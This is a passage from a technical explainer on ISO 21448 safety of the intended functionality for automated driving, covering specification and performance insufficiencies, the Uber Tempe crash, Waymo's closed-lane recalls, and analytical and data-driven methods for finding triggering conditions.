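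The requirements question concerns an imagined component, so answering it requires the written requirements, including the derived ones, which people outside the company can rarely see. Anyone who can test the car can at least partly answer the capability question, because it concerns the component in the car. Kidd and Spivey's night tests, for example, are evidence of what three cars could do, but not of what their manufacturers had required.

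The requirements question also works only if the requirements are specific enough for an engineer to check a component against them. If "avoid all collisions" counted as a requirement for a detector, a detector that met it would never contribute to a collision, and no specification could ever be insufficient. Developers often have no checkable requirements for a learned component, so the question cannot settle every case.

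A component that misses a written requirement may also have an ordinary fault, such as a programming mistake, which belongs under ISO 26262.

### Remedies

When only the specification is insufficient, developers change the requirements and then the components that implement them. In a conventional cruise control, this may mean replacing one formula. In a learned detector, adding a road sign to the specification means that developers must also collect and label pictures of it, retrain the network, and check that it has not become worse at recognising other signs.

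When the component lacks a capability, developers can improve the sensing, with a longer-range radar or a second type of sensor, or train the detector on more examples of the conditions in which it fails. But training cannot restore information that the sensor never captured. If a dark figure does not stand out from the noise in the camera image, more training images of dark figures will not help much, but better headlights or a thermal camera might.

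Developers can also leave the component unchanged and keep the vehicle out of situations the component cannot handle. Besides modifying the system, ISO lists restricting the function and handing over authority as measures, and both can help with either kind of insufficiency. In the stopping example, a speed limit of 110 km/h would shorten the stopping distance to 109 metres, just within the sensor's range.

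A restricted ODD helps only if it is enforced. Koopman and Widen compare a pilot, who is traditionally expected to avoid extreme weather, with a vehicle that has no human operator. The vehicle's system must itself refuse, by default, to start a trip outside its ODD. It must also respond safely when an unforeseen event, such as a bank of fog, suddenly forces it outside.

Handing control to a person has a similar weakness. At level 3, the system relies on a "fallback-ready user", who can take over within a time appropriate to their non-driving activity. At level 4, nobody has to be ready, so the system must reach a safer state by itself, for instance by stopping at the roadside. In both cases, the system must detect that it can't continue driving safely. A detector that misses a pedestrian without signalling any uncertainty will not prompt a handover.

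A restriction can also change whether a limitation counts as an insufficiency. ISO defines a functional modification as an alteration of a functional specification, so developers who lower the top speed because of a short-range sensor are changing the specification. The sensor's range stays the same, but it no longer contributes to the hazard, so it is no longer a performance insufficiency. If the developers know the sensor's range and still permit 130 km/h, the system has both a specification insufficiency and a performance insufficiency.

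### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

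| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
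| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The table shows that the classifier could not reliably recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night, which is a performance insufficiency. It is harder to tell whether the specification was also insufficient, because the NTSB describes how the software worked but not what Uber required of the classifier. Uber presumably required it to recognise pedestrians, but we can only guess whether any requirement mentioned people pushing bicycles.

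The changing labels were so harmful because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's classification changed. It then relied on a typical goal for the new class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but its more detailed description of the software qualifies this. If the software continually classified a person as a pedestrian, it might predict from their measured speed that they would cross away from a crosswalk.

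The NTSB documents a rule that discarded useful movement history when an object's label changed, and a missing provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. If these features reflect what Uber specified, they are specification insufficiencies, because a program that followed the specification perfectly would have made the same errors. It is also an inference that the failure required both the unstable classification and the discarded history. Either a stable label of "pedestrian" or a record of her movement that survived the label changes might have led to a correct prediction.

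A correct prediction would probably have come in time for the car to stop before the point of impact. The car was 74 metres from that point 3.9 seconds before the crash, and roughly 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the deceleration by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, and ignoring other delays, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

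The emergency braking is the clearest specification insufficiency in the case. The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), too late to prevent it within the software's braking limits. The design then suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. After that, the design specified a warning sound and a gradual slowdown. It allowed the hardest permitted braking only when the car could still avoid a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

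Police calculated that the car could have braked harder, at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. The software acted as designed, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The emergency response therefore had a specification insufficiency but not a performance insufficiency.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. A weakness in perception thus helped shape the rule, which left the operator to handle the emergency. No alert sounded when the suppression began. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact.

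The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of the contributing factors. Sorting the software's behaviour into ISO 21448's two kinds of insufficiency is an interpretation of the NTSB's findings. Uber's later changes fit that interpretation. The company made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and let the car brake as hard as permitted to reduce the severity of a crash. Both changes alter rules and need no new sensor. They do not prove that the old rules were the only problem, because a better rule can also compensate for weak perception.

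### Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, and the cause is less clear from the public documents than it was in Tempe. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars could drive into construction zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The report's field for describing the cause is blank.

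The recall followed two groups of incidents. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the April incidents to a failure to recognise the signs, but used the "and/or" wording for those in May.

The April incidents point to a performance insufficiency, because a system that fails to recognise a closure lacks a capability that the situation demands. They may also involve a specification insufficiency. If Waymo's requirements omitted certain signs or layouts, the case would resemble ISO's example of an uncommon road sign.

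A wrong priority suggests a specification insufficiency only if Waymo wrote the priority down. A car that followed a rule to avoid a nearby hazard, even if that meant crossing a line of cones, would be doing what its developers had asked. If the priority instead emerged from training, there may have been no rule to correct. It is unclear from the filing where the priorities came from.

Waymo's remedy addressed both explanations. From 16 June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them a more appropriate priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and give cars more remote assistance. It had restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and began to lift the second restriction on 25 June. These remedies do not show which explanation is right, because a company that was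 unsure would have good reason to act on both.

Waymo reported eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving. The department noted that the pattern had persisted despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps after May, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026).

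Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country and issued a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances, reported no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Stopping freeway rides keeps the cars away from the closures until Waymo has a remedy.

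At least part of the problem was therefore known by June, and the changes did not remove it. The recurrence does not show which kind of insufficiency remained. The new software may have recognised common arrangements of cones but not rarer ones, or the new priorities may have left out some conflict between a closure and another hazard. Waymo's logs could help to distinguish these possibilities. If a car had registered the closure before it drove in, the investigation should turn to the planner and its rules; otherwise, perception was inadequate for the situation.

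The public filing for a different Waymo recall contains some of this information. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Since the cars had detected the water, the weakness is more likely in how the software chose its response, although the detection may have been too late or too uncertain to justify a stop. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. These measures reduce the chance that a car will meet a flooded lane, whichever part of the software needs correcting.

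## Identifying triggering conditions by analysis

Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, developers search for potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions, and estimate whether the system's response to these conditions is acceptable. They can start this work by analysis, before they have a prototype to drive, and use the results to plan the design and the tests.

### How finely to describe a condition

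Suppose a pedestrian detector sometimes fails in wet weather, sometimes at sunset and sometimes for no apparent reason. An engineer could describe these conditions at different levels of detail, and the level determines what they can do next.

| Description | What an engineer can test | What an engineer can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Little, until someone fixes the intensity, because a detector that copes with drizzle may fail in a downpour | Driving in any rain, which a rain sensor can enforce, but which also rules out many safe journeys |
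| Low sun behind a pedestrian in pale clothing at 40 metres | One arrangement, which a test team can stage and then repeat with a single change | Driving towards a low sun, which the car can predict from the time, its position and its heading |
| A pattern of pixel values that no person can name | The recorded image and altered copies of it, but nothing on a test track | Nothing, because no sensor or map can warn the car in advance |

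A triggering condition is usually better described broadly for a restriction and narrowly for a test. For example, a detector may fail only on pedestrians in pale clothing when the car is driving towards a low sun. The car can't determine beforehand what a pedestrian will be wearing, so the restriction has to cover every drive towards a low sun.

Narrow descriptions also multiply quickly. If the sun's height and direction and the pedestrian's clothing, distance and posture each have five possible values, there are 3,125 combinations. Most of them will be harmless, and passing a test in one is weak evidence that the component would pass in the others.

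Even when engineers cannot name the pattern in a set of misses, they can add similar images to the training data, or estimate how often such misses occur without explaining them, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose.

The 2019 version of the standard gave little guidance on how specifically to describe a triggering condition. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, point out that one of its examples was "special road conditions" that produce misleading radar echoes, while another was heavy woollen coats, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. The second example could equally have been described as "soft material".

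Becker and colleagues kept their own list of triggering conditions general and showed how to refine it. For example, a camera may not detect lane markings that contrast poorly with the road. More specific versions of this condition include raised markers instead of painted lines, markings just after a change from asphalt to concrete, and short markings at roadworks. An expert they interviewed said the expert's organisation writes both general and specific conditions.

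In *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Rau, Becker and Brewer start with a general condition, such as a camera failing to detect landmarks that do not stand out from their surroundings. They then add a type of road (a motorway shoulder open to traffic), a local feature (a right-hand bend), a temporary circumstance (darkness without street lighting) and a departure from normal driving (missing lane markings). A team can build the resulting scenario in a simulator.

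Some countermeasures require the car to recognise the condition while driving. If an uncertainty cut-off like the one Patel and Jung studied fails in a new condition, the detector's supplier can choose a separate cut-off for that condition, but the car then needs a signal that the condition is present. A single cut-off for several conditions needs no signal, but it has to meet the target in all of them. The vehicle manufacturer can also restrict the ODD or add a safeguard in tracking, sensor fusion or motion planning.

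### The methods in Clause 7

According to Becker and colleagues, the 2019 version described two parallel approaches. Analysts could start from a component's known limits and ask which situations would expose them, or start from the environment and foreseeable misuse and ask what could go wrong. The 2022 standard has a longer table of methods. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* lists ten of them as relevant to a trajectory planner, the software that chooses a car's path. These ten also suit a pedestrian detector, as the examples in the right-hand column show.

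| What analysts examine | Illustration for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The requirement to detect pedestrians does not mention people in wheelchairs |
| ODD, use cases and scenarios | The ODD includes streets where children step out between parked cars |
| Boundary values | The lowest permitted light level coincides with the highest permitted speed |
| System architecture, including redundancy | A radar has to confirm each detection, but a small child returns a weak echo |
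| Functional dependencies | The detector relies on the camera's exposure control, which adjusts slowly at a tunnel exit |
| Common triggering conditions | Lists for similar systems include glare and fog |
| Field experience and lessons learnt | Customers report missed pedestrians under one type of street lamp |
| Algorithms and their outputs | A step that removes duplicate boxes deletes one of two people walking close together |
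| Internal and external interfaces | Image compression blurs small figures before the detector receives them |
| Actuators and their limits | Wet leaves lengthen the braking distance, so the detector has to find people earlier |

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, criticise the standard for offering a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors but no concrete method for identifying new triggering conditions. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, still found no mature method. Wan proposed an ontology, which formally describes scenarios, insufficiencies, hazardous manoeuvres and the links between them, and built a software tool based on it.

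Requirements analysis is especially weak for a learned component because it may have few written requirements. ISO's separate list for planning algorithms includes "known insufficiencies of the specification of machine learning", but this item helps only with insufficiencies that someone has already found.

### Guidewords for computer vision

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, is an established way to find unexpected deviations. A team takes a parameter of the plant, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, the team asks what the deviation would mean, what could cause it and what would follow. The guidewords help the team consider deviations it would otherwise overlook.

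Oliver Zendel and colleagues adapted this procedure to computer vision in 2015 and called it CV-HAZOP. Their model follows information from the light sources, the medium light travels through and the objects in view to the camera's optics and electronics, and then to the algorithm. Each of these has parameters, such as the position, intensity and colour of a light source. Extra guidewords cover space and time, including "where else" and "faster".

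The analysis of one combination has five steps:

1. Choose a part of the model and one of its parameters.
2. Apply a guideword and describe what the combination means physically.
3. Work out how the image would change.
4. Work out which error the algorithm could make.
5. Turn the result into a test.

For a pedestrian detector, an analyst can apply the guideword "where else" to the position of a light source. The developers may have pictured the sun overhead or behind the camera, but it could also be just above the horizon, directly behind the pedestrian. Sunlight then enters the lens, scatters inside it and lowers the contrast of the whole image. The sky may be so bright that the camera records it as plain white, and the edges of a pale coat can disappear into it. The detector's score for the pedestrian may then fall below the threshold.

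To make this testable, the team has to replace the words with numbers. The sun might stand 5 to 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of the line from the camera to an adult-sized mannequin in a pale coat. The car approaches at 50 km/h from beyond 40 metres. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If the detector first misses the mannequin at 40 metres, it has 19 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to recover. At 20 frames per second, the detector would fail the test if it missed the mannequin in more than roughly 28 consecutive frames.

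The team should then repeat the approach with a dark coat, and again with the sun behind the camera. If the detector fails only when the coat is pale and the sun is ahead, both belong in the triggering condition. If it also misses the dark coat, the team can remove the clothing from the description, and the condition is broader than they thought. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* notes that the conditions found by analysis can serve as test scenarios for perception, but that the 2019 standard did not specify the form of the tests.

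In CV-HAZOP, applying twelve guidewords to eight parameters for each of the six parts of the model would give 576 combinations. Many would be meaningless for a given camera, but someone has to decide which ones.

### System-theoretic process analysis

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which works backwards from what the vehicle must not do, whereas CV-HAZOP works forwards from the scene to the algorithm. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident can happen when a controller gives a dangerous command or fails to give a necessary one.

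Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what can command the vehicle and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they look for unsafe control actions, such as a brake command that is missing, unnecessary, late, or too short. Finally, they look for causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might act this way.

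Becker and colleagues searched systematically for unsafe control actions by listing the contexts in which a controller might act. The context for a request that the driver take over, for instance, depends on whether the driver is attentive, inattentive or in an unknown state, and on whether the car is well within its ODD, approaching the limit or at it, which gives nine contexts. Applying the study's six guidewords to each context gave the analysts 54 questions about this one command. They then merged overlapping results using a standard algorithm for simplifying logical expressions.

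The causal scenarios came from examining component limitations, the environment and foreseeable misuse. In one case, the unsafe control action was steering away from the centre of the lane, possibly because the software had mistaken skid marks for lane lines.

For a pedestrian detector, the unsafe control action might be that the planner does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path. The detector may have missed the pedestrian, or it may have kept changing the pedestrian's label, as in Tempe. Alternatively, the planner may have assumed that the pedestrian would wait. Low sun is a plausible trigger for the missed detection, but the planner's wrong assumption is more likely to be triggered by the pedestrian's behaviour, such as hesitating at the kerb and then running.

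STPA can reveal conditions that an analysis of the image would not. But once it reaches "the detector does not report the pedestrian", it does not help identify which images cause the problem. For that, analysts still need knowledge of cameras and networks, or a list like CV-HAZOP's.

*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* also uses STPA to identify triggering conditions. However, the results need checking against the definition in ISO 21448. The trajectory-planner study reviewed the conditions from an earlier STPA of a lane-keeping system and concluded that some did not meet it.

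### A motorway system on paper

In a study for NHTSA, Becker and colleagues analysed a generic level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane and changes lanes on motorways. They identified four vehicle-level hazards and 81 "triggering events", the term in the 2019 standard. Of the events, 59 concerned the system's limits and 22 concerned drivers and their interaction with the system. They also proposed 126 countermeasures.

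Of the 59 system-related entries, 10 concern the camera, 6 the radar, 4 satellite positioning and maps, 35 algorithms and 4 the system as a whole. Many of the algorithm entries would not count as triggering conditions today. For example, the entry that the lane software "may incorrectly determine the edges of features" describes a wrong output but no circumstance on the road that could cause it. The entry about skid marks does include such a circumstance.

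An appendix makes some of the general entries more useful by linking them to particular circumstances. For covered lane markings that the camera cannot detect, it lists snow, sand, mud, slush and standing water as direct causes. It lists bends, narrow lanes and merging lanes separately, as circumstances that could make a test harder. A test team can combine one of these with a direct cause.

The study's 210 scenario variables came partly from the coding manuals of a US database of fatal crashes. The crash variables helped the analysts think about how other people behave. For example, a system may follow the vehicle ahead when lane markings are missing, and the crash variables prompted the analysts to ask what happens if that vehicle is swerving. They also led the analysts to add an entry on conditions a camera may be unable to detect, such as wind and black ice.

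The study relied on analysis alone, without simulation or testing, and did not examine an actual car. Its entries are therefore candidates to consider when analysing a real one. A structured search can produce this many candidates, but the study did not establish how many of them would lead to hazardous behaviour.

### A trajectory planner

The trajectory-planner study is more selective about what counts as a condition. Its planner uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best path for the next six seconds from a mathematical model of the car. The planner is not a learned component, so the analysts could inspect its equations and assumptions. They used six of the ten methods in the table above, held a brainstorming session on locations and surroundings, and listed 40 potential triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies.

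Several findings follow directly from the design. If a stationary obstacle lies just beyond the distance that the planner considers, a fast car may be unable to stop once the obstacle comes within it. The study therefore limits the speed to

v_max = T · a

where T is the six-second planning time and a the deceleration that the road allows. At 6 m/s², the limit is 36 m/s, or 130 km/h. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², it falls to 65 km/h.

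Other conditions led to changes in the ODD. The study raised the minimum temperature from −20 °C to 4 °C to exclude snow and ice, and restricted the planner to motorways with a fence that keeps large animals out. For traffic jams, it added a driving mode that leaves a lane free for emergency vehicles.

Different methods often led to the same condition. For example, a wrong-way driver came up in both the ODD analysis and the brainstorming session. The same analysts applied all the methods and could have overlooked the same things each time, so this overlap is less reassuring than it would be if independent teams had applied them.

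For the boundary value analysis, testing every combination of extreme values would have required too many simulations, so the study considers only pairs, such as the strongest permitted side wind on the most steeply banked road. This could miss a hazard that needs three extremes at once. The pairs are still only potential triggering conditions, because the study leaves the large-scale simulations to future work.

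Some conditions, including dirty lane markings and direct sunlight, came from earlier work on lane keeping. It is unclear whether these affect the planner or only the perception software that supplies it with lane positions. The study assumes the planner receives accurate maps and a complete list of nearby objects, so the study cannot answer this question.

One insufficiency has no known triggering condition. The planner's numerical solver can fail to find a path even when a safe one exists, for example because of rounding errors. This resembles the nameless pixel pattern. However, the planner reports the solver's failure, so the system can switch to a backup, whereas a detector usually gives no warning when it misses a pedestrian.

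### A braking robot

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) analyses a mobile robot that brakes for obstacles. Four lidar sensors map the occupied space around the robot, and the software triggers the emergency brake when an object comes too close. In the basic scenario, the robot drives at a constant speed along a dry one-way road towards a stationary object.

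The researchers built a database of potential conditions that runs from broad categories down to intensities. "Environmental conditions", for instance, contains "weather", which contains "snow", which in turn contains light, medium and heavy snow. They then added one condition at a time to the basic scenario and discussed with developers which part of the system it would affect. The published extract gives measurable thresholds:

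| Condition | Threshold | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | Visibility below 0.5 km and more than 5 mm of precipitation per hour | The lidar detects the object too late |
| Heavy fog | Visibility below 0.2 km | The system takes fog for an object and brakes |
| Heavy rain | More than 7.6 mm of precipitation per hour | The robot needs longer to stop on the wet road |

These thresholds make the conditions testable, but they are not necessarily the points at which the robot becomes unsafe. The robot starts braking at the distance

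d = v · t + ½ · a · t² + (v + a · t)² / (2b)

where v is its speed, t its response time, a the acceleration it might still have during that time and b its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a deceleration of 5 m/s², this gives 40 metres. A robot that keeps a steady speed until it brakes needs only 33 metres, so it has some margin. It would hit the object only if the wet road reduced its deceleration below about 3.7 m/s².

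Whether that happens depends on the tyres and the road surface as well as the rain. A light shower on smooth asphalt could be worse than heavy rain on a rough, well-drained road. Grip would therefore describe the condition for the braking hazard better than rainfall. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues propose a countermeasure that partly accounts for grip, in which the robot would detect rain and assume weaker braking when it calculates the distance.

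Adding one condition at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of a problem, but it misses conditions that are dangerous only together. For example, light fog might slightly reduce the lidar's range and a damp road might slightly increase the stopping distance, but only the combination would cause a collision. The researchers describe this as a first iteration and plan to compare test results with the robot's performance in the basic scenario.

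### Language models as proposers

Much of this work is filling in tables, and researchers have begun to use large language models to draft the entries. The usefulness of these drafts depends on how someone checks them.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a language model receives the first two steps of an STPA and proposes unsafe control actions. An engineer reviews them and adds others. The model then proposes causal scenarios, which an engineer also reviews. In a trial with an aircraft braking controller, human annotators rated unsafe control actions as correct and useful in 39 of 50 annotations, correct but useless in 6, and incorrect in 5. For the causal scenarios, 49 of 50 annotations were "correct and useful".

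These figures measure only the quality of the conditions the model proposed, so a list of ten sensible conditions would score 100% even if it omitted the most dangerous one. The example also comes from the published STPA handbook, which may have been in the model's training data.

Omissions are the more serious problem in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. A manual inspection of errors showed that models often identified the main malfunction but left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. These details affect the risk rating in an analysis of malfunctions, and they may themselves be the triggering conditions an analyst is looking for. The benchmark did not test whether models can find triggering conditions, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's list of them as complete.

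A simulator can check a proposal by running it, which a reviewer can't do. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, language models write layouts for a simulated environment, with features such as clutter, narrow passages and objects that block the view. Users can add safety rules in plain language, such as keeping away from tables. The simulator then runs each layout and flags it if the navigation software violates a safety limit.

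The layouts are positions on a grid, without realistic images. They can represent a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but not one in a pale coat against a low sun. To confirm a triggering condition like the second one for a camera-based detector, developers would need a test track or a simulator that renders light and materials realistically.

A useful further test would measure omissions directly. A manufacturer could withhold conditions it had discovered on the road, ask a model to analyse the original design, and count how many of those conditions the model proposes. The conditions would have to be unpublished, so the model could not have read about them.

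### What analysts do not think to ask

All these methods rely on a person, or a model trained on human writing, to suggest why a component might fail. People know what they find hard to see, and engineers know what disturbs a lens or a radar, but a neural network may depend on other features of its input.

Analysts might overlook reflective clothing as a possible triggering condition. In Kidd and Spivey's night tests, two of the three cars did not slow for a mannequin wearing reflective strips. The crash variables used by Becker and colleagues include pedestrians who are hard to see because of dark clothing or missing lights, a problem that reflective strips would seem to solve. Applying the guideword "more" to an object's reflectance could have led an analyst to ask whether the strips hinder detection. An analyst who thought like a driver might still have dismissed the idea, because a brighter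 pedestrian seems easier to detect.

A neural network can perform well on ordinary pictures while using cues that people would consider secondary. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which people and image classifiers identified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while the networks often answered "elephant". Those networks classified single objects and were not pedestrian detectors, so the result does not show which cues any particular car relies on.

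*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes unknown dangerous scenarios that involve an unknown factor from those that involve an unknown combination of known factors. Analysts can work through combinations of sun, rain and clothing because all three are already on their lists. But if a detector depends on the texture of a coat or the pattern of the paving behind it, and nobody has listed that factor, combining the listed factors will not produce the triggering condition.

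Analysts can narrow this gap by examining the training data as well as the scene. If nearly all the pedestrians in the images stand on pavements, the network may have learned to use pavements as a cue for pedestrians, and a person on a motorway becomes a potential triggering condition. But someone must still notice the regularity, and a large image set contains far more regularities than people can name. Adee and colleagues therefore use statistical tests to select scenes before asking experts which conditions those scenes contain.

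## Discovering triggering conditions from data, simulation and driving

Developers can use failures to look for triggering conditions that nobody has listed. They use software to pick out the scenes, images or journeys in which a component performed unexpectedly badly, then examine what those cases have in common.

### Scenes that fit the known conditions badly

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Adee and colleagues built one with experts to model what makes a lidar detector miss objects. In their network, weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something blocks the view) and truncation (the object lies partly outside the sensor's view) affect whether the detector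 misses an object.

Four lidar sensors on the roof of a car collected the data, mostly on European motorways, and the detector was a neural network. The paper reports a dataset of about 20,000 data points, but its counts for motorways (199,645) and towns (863) add up to about 200,000.

The method has six steps:

1. Fill in the tables by counting, using 80% of the data. If the detector missed 30 of 1,000 heavily occluded objects, for example, the table entry is 3%.
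2. For each object in the other 20%, look up the probability that the tables give to what actually happened.
3. Calculate a p-value, which is roughly the share of the first 80% with an outcome at least as improbable.
4. Flag a scene if more than 5% of its objects have p-values of 5% or less.
5. Ask experts to inspect the flagged scenes. For each one, they either name a condition that the diagram lacks or attribute the scene to chance.
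6. Add the new condition to the diagram, recalculate the tables and count the flagged scenes again.

Suppose the tables give an unobstructed car a 1% chance of being missed, and only 2% of the training data had outcomes that improbable. If the detector misses three of the 20 unobstructed cars in a scene, 15% of its objects have low p-values, so the method flags the scene.

On average, the method flagged under 4% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. The experts examined 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and named a possible new condition in 33 of them. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, in 20 scenes each. They also noted cars loaded on a trailer in five scenes and human annotation errors in eight.

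Adee and colleagues then changed the diagram and repeated the test. Fewer flagged scenes mean that the new diagram fits the data better.

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
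| Motorway or town affects missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive, too little data from towns |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) affects missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The diagram omitted traffic density, although the paper's introduction mentions it as an influence on lidar. An analyst would be more likely to overlook a car on a trailer, but the researchers had no labels for this condition, so they could not retest it.

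The method also assumes that the rare scenes are in the test data and not in the training data, but dividing the data randomly puts some in both. The tables then reflect some of the rare scenes, which can make the others look less surprising.

### Grouping a detector's errors

Developers can also search the errors directly, without a diagram of causes. They look for error slices, which are subsets of the data that people can describe, such as "pedestrians in dark clothing", and in which the detector errs much more often than overall.

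The main obstacle is that images rarely come with labels for clothing or blur. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) generates these labels with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The method crops each pedestrian out of the image, and CLIP chooses between descriptions. A search algorithm then goes through the attributes singly and in pairs, and ranks the resulting subsets by error rate and size.

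CLIP makes mistakes, and these can hide a weakness by mixing the groups. In a dataset of US street scenes, BDD100K, hand checks suggested that CLIP's label was right for 76% of the pedestrians it called dark-clothed and 81% of those it called bright-clothed. The researchers correct for this with

e_dark = (o_dark · r_bright − o_bright · (1 − r_dark)) / (r_dark + r_bright − 1)

where o is the miss rate observed under each label and r the share of correct labels. If the detector missed 12% of the pedestrians labelled dark and 8% of those labelled bright, the corrected rates would be 13.7% and 6.7%. The gap grows from 4 to 7 percentage points. The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and the researchers found that this is not always true. A blurred figure at night, for instance, may defeat both.

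On BDD100K, the detector missed an estimated 22% of pedestrians in the worst of the five top-ranked subsets, compared with about 6% overall. That subset contained 14% of the pedestrians. Occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak subsets. The search can find unexpected pairs of attributes, but only among attributes that someone has already listed.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose conditions in plain words instead of working from a fixed list. The model draws on both general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, then estimates from 0 to 1 how well a condition such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" applies to each object. The method keeps the condition if the detector's error rate rises with this score.

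The evaluation used more than 12,000 images, for which three experts had defined 21 kinds of detection error. On average, 73% of the ten best matches for each kind were correct, compared with 63% for the strongest competing method. The new method needed 102 descriptions, while the competing method produced 3,666 combinations of tags. The results also helped fix errors. Giving extra weight to images of partly hidden bicycles during retraining raised the average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 for ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

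This benchmark provides little evidence about whether methods can find conditions that experts would miss. The researchers replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside the experts' categories, so a method could not earn credit for finding a new category. The proposals from general knowledge were also more successful than those drawn from the images, scoring 62% alone compared with 21%.

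People can also explore the subsets themselves. In a trial of the analysis tool *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined 13 error subsets of a car detector. One consisted mainly of airport scenes, where the detector mistook trucks and aircraft for cars and missed cars behind luggage carts. An analyst thinking about public roads might never have listed airports.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A recorded dataset contains only what happened during the recording, but a simulator can produce new situations. In search-based testing, an algorithm uses the result of each simulated drive to choose the next ones. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Autoware Mini, driving software that also runs on a university's research car. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car. Versions of the scenario differ only in the car's speed, the pedestrian's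 speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk.

The search imitates evolution:

1. Choose 20 versions spread across the permitted values.
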